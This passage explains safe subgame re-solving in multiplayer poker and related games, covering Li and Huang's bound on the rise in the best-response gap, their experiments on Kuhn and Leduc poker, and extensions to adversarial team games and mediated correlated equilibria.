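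- **Θ, the possible change in total payoff.** Take the difference between the highest and lowest sum of all players' payoffs at any ending of the subgame, and multiply it by the probability that the blueprint leads there. If the total varies less than that across all strategy profiles of the whole game, Θ is the smaller figure.
- **M_q, opponent q's gains inside the subgame.** For each private hand, find how much more q could earn with a best response to the new strategy than the hand's blueprint value. Count only increases, weight each by the probability that chance and the other players bring q there with that hand, and add them up. The theorem sums M_q over all opponents.
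- **ε, the solving error.** This is the part of A that the new strategy fails to collect.

The transfer game shows the effect of opponents' gains, because player 3's extra unit makes M equal to 1 and every other term is zero. Three two-player games show the effects of the other terms. In the first two rows of the table below, player 2 can stay out or enter, and enters in the blueprint. Player 1 then makes the only choice in the subgame. Each pair of payoffs lists player 1's first.

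| What raises the gap | If player 2 stays out | Blueprint's choice | New choice | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncollected value | −1, +1 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in total payoff | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solving error | not an option | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the uncollected-value game, player 2 was already making a mistake by entering. Re-solving lets player 1 punish the mistake, so staying out would now improve player 2's result by 2 instead of 1. Player 1's strategy is no more exploitable than before, because a perfect opponent would stay out and win 1 from either strategy. The change is therefore safe in the two-player theorem's sense. The best-response gap is a stricter measure here because it includes every player's gain from deviating, so it can increase without harming the re-solving player.

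In the game where the total payoff changes, player 1 destroys one unit of player 2's money at no cost to player 1. Player 2 can't earn more in the subgame than before, so M is zero and Θ alone accounts for the rise. In the solving-error game, the solver returns a worse action.

That game also shows that the four-term sum can be too cautious. Player 1's mistake gives player 2 an extra unit, so M and ε are both 1 and the sum allows a rise of 2. Li and Huang also prove a sharper version:

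Gap(σ′) − Gap(σ) ≤ max(ε, A − ε + Σ M_q + Θ)

For the solving-error game this gives max(1, 0 − 1 + 1 + 0) = 1, which is the actual rise. The sharper bound is exact in all four games, so it needs every term.

### Why the total payoff doesn't change in poker

In poker without a house fee, the players' winnings add up to zero at every ending, so the highest and lowest totals are the same and Θ is zero. But the transfer game is also zero-sum, so a constant total doesn't prevent harm by itself.

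A card room usually takes a fee, called a rake, from the pot, so a strategy that leads to larger pots can cost the players money as a group. Li and Huang tested fees of 2.5, 5 and 10 percent of the pot, capped at one chip. Θ was at most 8.4 percent of the largest possible payoff in three-player Kuhn poker and 0.7 percent in three-player Leduc. The measured changes in total payoff were much smaller, at most 0.008 antes. Once a program has the new strategy, it can use the measured change in place of Θ.

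### How the proof works

A player's possible gain from deviating is the value of their best response minus what they currently earn. This gain can grow because the best response becomes more valuable or because the player earns less, and the proof bounds both changes.

1. Nobody else has changed strategy, so the re-solving player's best response is worth the same as before. The re-solving player now earns A − ε more, so their possible gain falls by that amount. If A − ε is negative, the possible gain rises, but by no more than ε.
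2. Divide an opponent's deviation into what they do before the subgame and what they do with each hand inside it. Payoffs outside the subgame have not changed. Inside it, each hand can earn at most its blueprint value plus the increase counted in M_q. The opponent's best response therefore becomes more valuable by at most M_q.
3. The opponent may also earn less than before. If the total payoff is constant, the other players have gained whatever this one lost. The re-solving player gained A − ε. Each remaining opponent r gained at most M_r, because continuing to follow the blueprint is one of the responses that M_r already allows for. If the total can change, the loss may be larger by up to Θ.
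4. Adding the limits from steps 2 and 3 shows that no opponent's possible gain rises by more than A − ε + Σ M_q + Θ. The gap is the largest of the players' possible gains, so it can't rise by more than the largest of these increases.

The zero-sum property plays a smaller role here than in the two-player proof. It only lets the program use everyone else's gains to calculate how much one opponent may have lost.

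### How often re-solving did harm

Li and Huang tested the theorem on three-player Kuhn poker and on a three-player Leduc game with six cards and two betting rounds. They used blueprints of varying quality. Some came from short or long runs of CFR, some from an abstraction that merged two cards, and some from mixing good strategies with random play. They re-solved from every public state after the first action in Kuhn and from every start of the second round in Leduc, for each player still acting. This gave 56 updates per method in Kuhn and 540 in Leduc.

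An update counted as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. The program accepted an update if the check showed that it could not be harmful, and otherwise kept the blueprint. The check in these tests was tighter than the four-term bound. For each player, it took the possible gain under the blueprint, subtracted the change in that player's winnings, and added M_q if the player was an opponent. It then compared the largest result with the old gap.

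| Game | How the new strategy was computed | Harmful | Accepted | Average gain for the re-solving player, in antes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 0.0164 |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% | 0.0082 |
| Kuhn | Gadget weighted by every player's range | 20% | 43% | 0.0087 |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% | 0.0063 |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% | 0.0031 |
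| Leduc | Gadget weighted by every player's range | 2% | 87% | 0.0034 |

The check rejected every harmful update, but it also rejected many harmless ones. With the standard gadget, 71 percent of the Kuhn updates were harmless but the check accepted only 41 percent, so it unnecessarily rejected 30 percent of all Kuhn updates. In Leduc, it unnecessarily rejected 12 percent. In another 162 updates on small random games, the check rejected all 19 harmful ones and accepted 104 of the 143 harmless ones.

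The average gains in the table include updates that the check rejected, so they don't show how much of the improvement remains without those updates. A program could also limit harm by moving only part of the way from the blueprint to the gadget's solution. In Kuhn, moving a quarter of the way reduced the share of harmful updates from 29 to 2 percent, but the average gain fell from 0.0082 to 0.0020 antes.

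The tolerance of 0.02 is loose when the blueprint is already good. For the Kuhn blueprint with a gap of 0.0014, an accepted update could leave a gap fifteen times as large. With a tolerance of zero, the check accepted none of the standard gadget's updates in Kuhn and 47 percent in Leduc.

Li and Huang also tested Kuhn poker with four, five and six players. With six players, re-solving took about 170 minutes per update on one processor core, and the check took about 27 seconds. The standard gadget was harmful in four of 11 six-player updates and none of nine five-player updates, but these samples are too small to show a trend.

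Calculating the gap exactly over the whole six-player game also took about half a minute, so the check saved no time there. It does save time when the subgame is a small part of the game. Li and Huang kept a subgame fixed and surrounded it with more and more copies of the rest of a small game. A version of the check confined to the subgame took 2 milliseconds throughout, while an exact calculation went from 2 milliseconds to 145 milliseconds.

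### Whether Pluribus could use the check

Li and Huang write that their check can be attached directly to real-time programs such as Pluribus. But their theorem doesn't apply to some of Pluribus's searches, because it requires knowing the most each opponent could earn by any play down to the end of the hand. Pluribus's depth-limited flop search allows opponents only four continuation strategies, and the check would underestimate an opponent's gains if the opponent's best response isn't one of the four. Li and Huang call the extension to depth-limited search the main open problem.

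On the turn and river, Pluribus searches to the end of the hand, so this obstacle disappears. Nobody has tried the check on hold'em, though, and the calculation would still be large. The check needs an exact best response for each opponent, and with three players on the river there are about 966 million possible deals.

A program for hold'em also couldn't use the version of the check from the experiments, because that version needs each player's possible gain under the blueprint over the whole game, which nobody can compute. Li and Huang give another version that needs only information from the subgame. It limits the rise in the gap to

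max(−g₁, M₂ − g₂, M₃ − g₃, …)

where player 1 is re-solving and g is the change in each player's average winnings. In a game without a house fee, the changes add up to zero. If player 1 earns more, some opponent must earn less, and the expression is above zero. So the program could show that a profitable update raises the gap only slightly, but never that it doesn't raise the gap at all.

The theorem limits the rise from a change in one subgame, and for a series of changes these limits have to be added together. As with gifts, the program has to count every subgame it might re-solve, not just those it reaches, so in hold'em a fixed allowance of 0.02 for each would permit an enormous total. The allowance would have to shrink with the probability of reaching the subgame. Li and Huang tested series of up to three updates in 14 small games and found no sign that the limits grew worse from one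 update to the next.

The theorem also applies only when a single player changes strategy and everyone else follows the blueprint. That condition doesn't hold against professionals, who don't follow Pluribus's blueprint, or among five copies of Pluribus, which would all re-solve.

A change can pass the check perfectly and still leave the re-solving player worse protected. In Offense-Defense, MacQueen and Wright's game of two attackers and a defender, suppose that player 0 defends in the blueprint while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and that re-solving makes player 0 relax. Everyone still earns zero, no single player can gain by deviating, and all four terms of the theorem are zero. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses two chips, whereas defending would have lost nothing.

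### Safe re-solving for teams

Stronger guarantees are available when the players form two teams. Suppose the members of each team agree on a plan before the game, including shared random choices that the other team can't see, but can't communicate once play begins. Each team then plays as if a coordinator told every member what to do with each hand they might hold. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions, such a game is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, so exploitability has its usual meaning.

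The conversion takes a lot of computation because the coordinator must instruct each member without using what the others have seen. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes this as a game in which the coordinator has imperfect recall, as though it forgot one member's cards before advising the next. In the worst case, a full description of a team's options grows exponentially with the size of the game.

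Zhang, Carminati and colleagues extended max-margin re-solving to this setting in *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* (2022). Their method tracks *beliefs*, the sets of positions that are possible given what all the team's members know and the instructions so far. It maximises the smallest margin over the opponents' beliefs at the start of the subgame, whereas the two-player version maximises it over the opponent's hands. They proved that a team can apply the method at every public state it reaches, each time starting from its latest strategy, without becoming more exploitable than it was with the blueprint.

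The program starts with a few strategies and adds one best response at a time, instead of writing out every option. The current strategy remains among the choices, so the program can stop after one round without ending up with a worse strategy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with deliberately rough blueprints on 16 small games in which a team plays against one opponent, including Kuhn and Leduc poker with colluding players. In a four-player Kuhn game, three colluders playing the blueprint lost 0.354 per hand to a perfect opponent. Re-solving reduced the loss to 0.046, and the smallest possible loss was 0.030. On average, re-solving removed about 65 percent of the difference between the blueprint and the best possible result, and 39 percent when the program had time for only about one round per move. The smallest improvement was 8.5 percent, in a simplified bridge endgame.

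Unlike Li and Huang's check, this guarantee holds for any strategy the method returns. In poker, though, it would mainly help players who collude. A program facing five independent opponents could use it only by treating them as a team, which would reduce its profits.

### Safe re-solving with a mediator

Another guarantee applies when a mediator coordinates the players. An *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* is a version of correlated equilibrium in which the mediator recommends one action at a time and stops advising anyone who disobeys. The game need not be zero-sum.

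Ling and Fang (2022), in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, let the mediator begin with a rough plan for the whole game and re-solve the subgame that the players reach. They call the new plan safe if

δ′(r) ≤ max(0, δ(r)) for every recommendation r

where δ(r) is the most a player could gain by disobeying r under the old plan, and δ′(r) is the same amount under the new one. A player who was content to obey must remain so, and one who had a reason to disobey must not get a stronger one.

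A player deciding early in the game whether to disobey has to consider how the mediator would re-solve every possible subgame, but the mediator wants to solve only one. Ling and Fang give each subgame a minimum value for players who have obeyed and a maximum for those who haven't. They set these limits so that the whole plan is safe if every subgame respects its own. The old plan always meets the limits, so the mediator can always find a solution. A multiplayer poker program that re-solved one subgame at a time would need a similar way to divide the overall safety limits among subgames.

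They tested this in a version of Battleships where each player hides one ship, gains 1 point for sinking the opponent's ship and loses 2 points if their own is sunk. Each sinking therefore lowers the players' combined score by a point, so a mediator can help both by making sinkings rarer. With six squares and three shots each, re-solving after the first exchange of shots reduced the probability of a later sinking from about 44 to 28 percent. Each subgame took at most ten seconds to solve, and re-solving gave neither player a reason to disobey the mediator.

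Ling and Fang's proof covers only two players and games without chance events, so it excludes any game that begins with a random deal.
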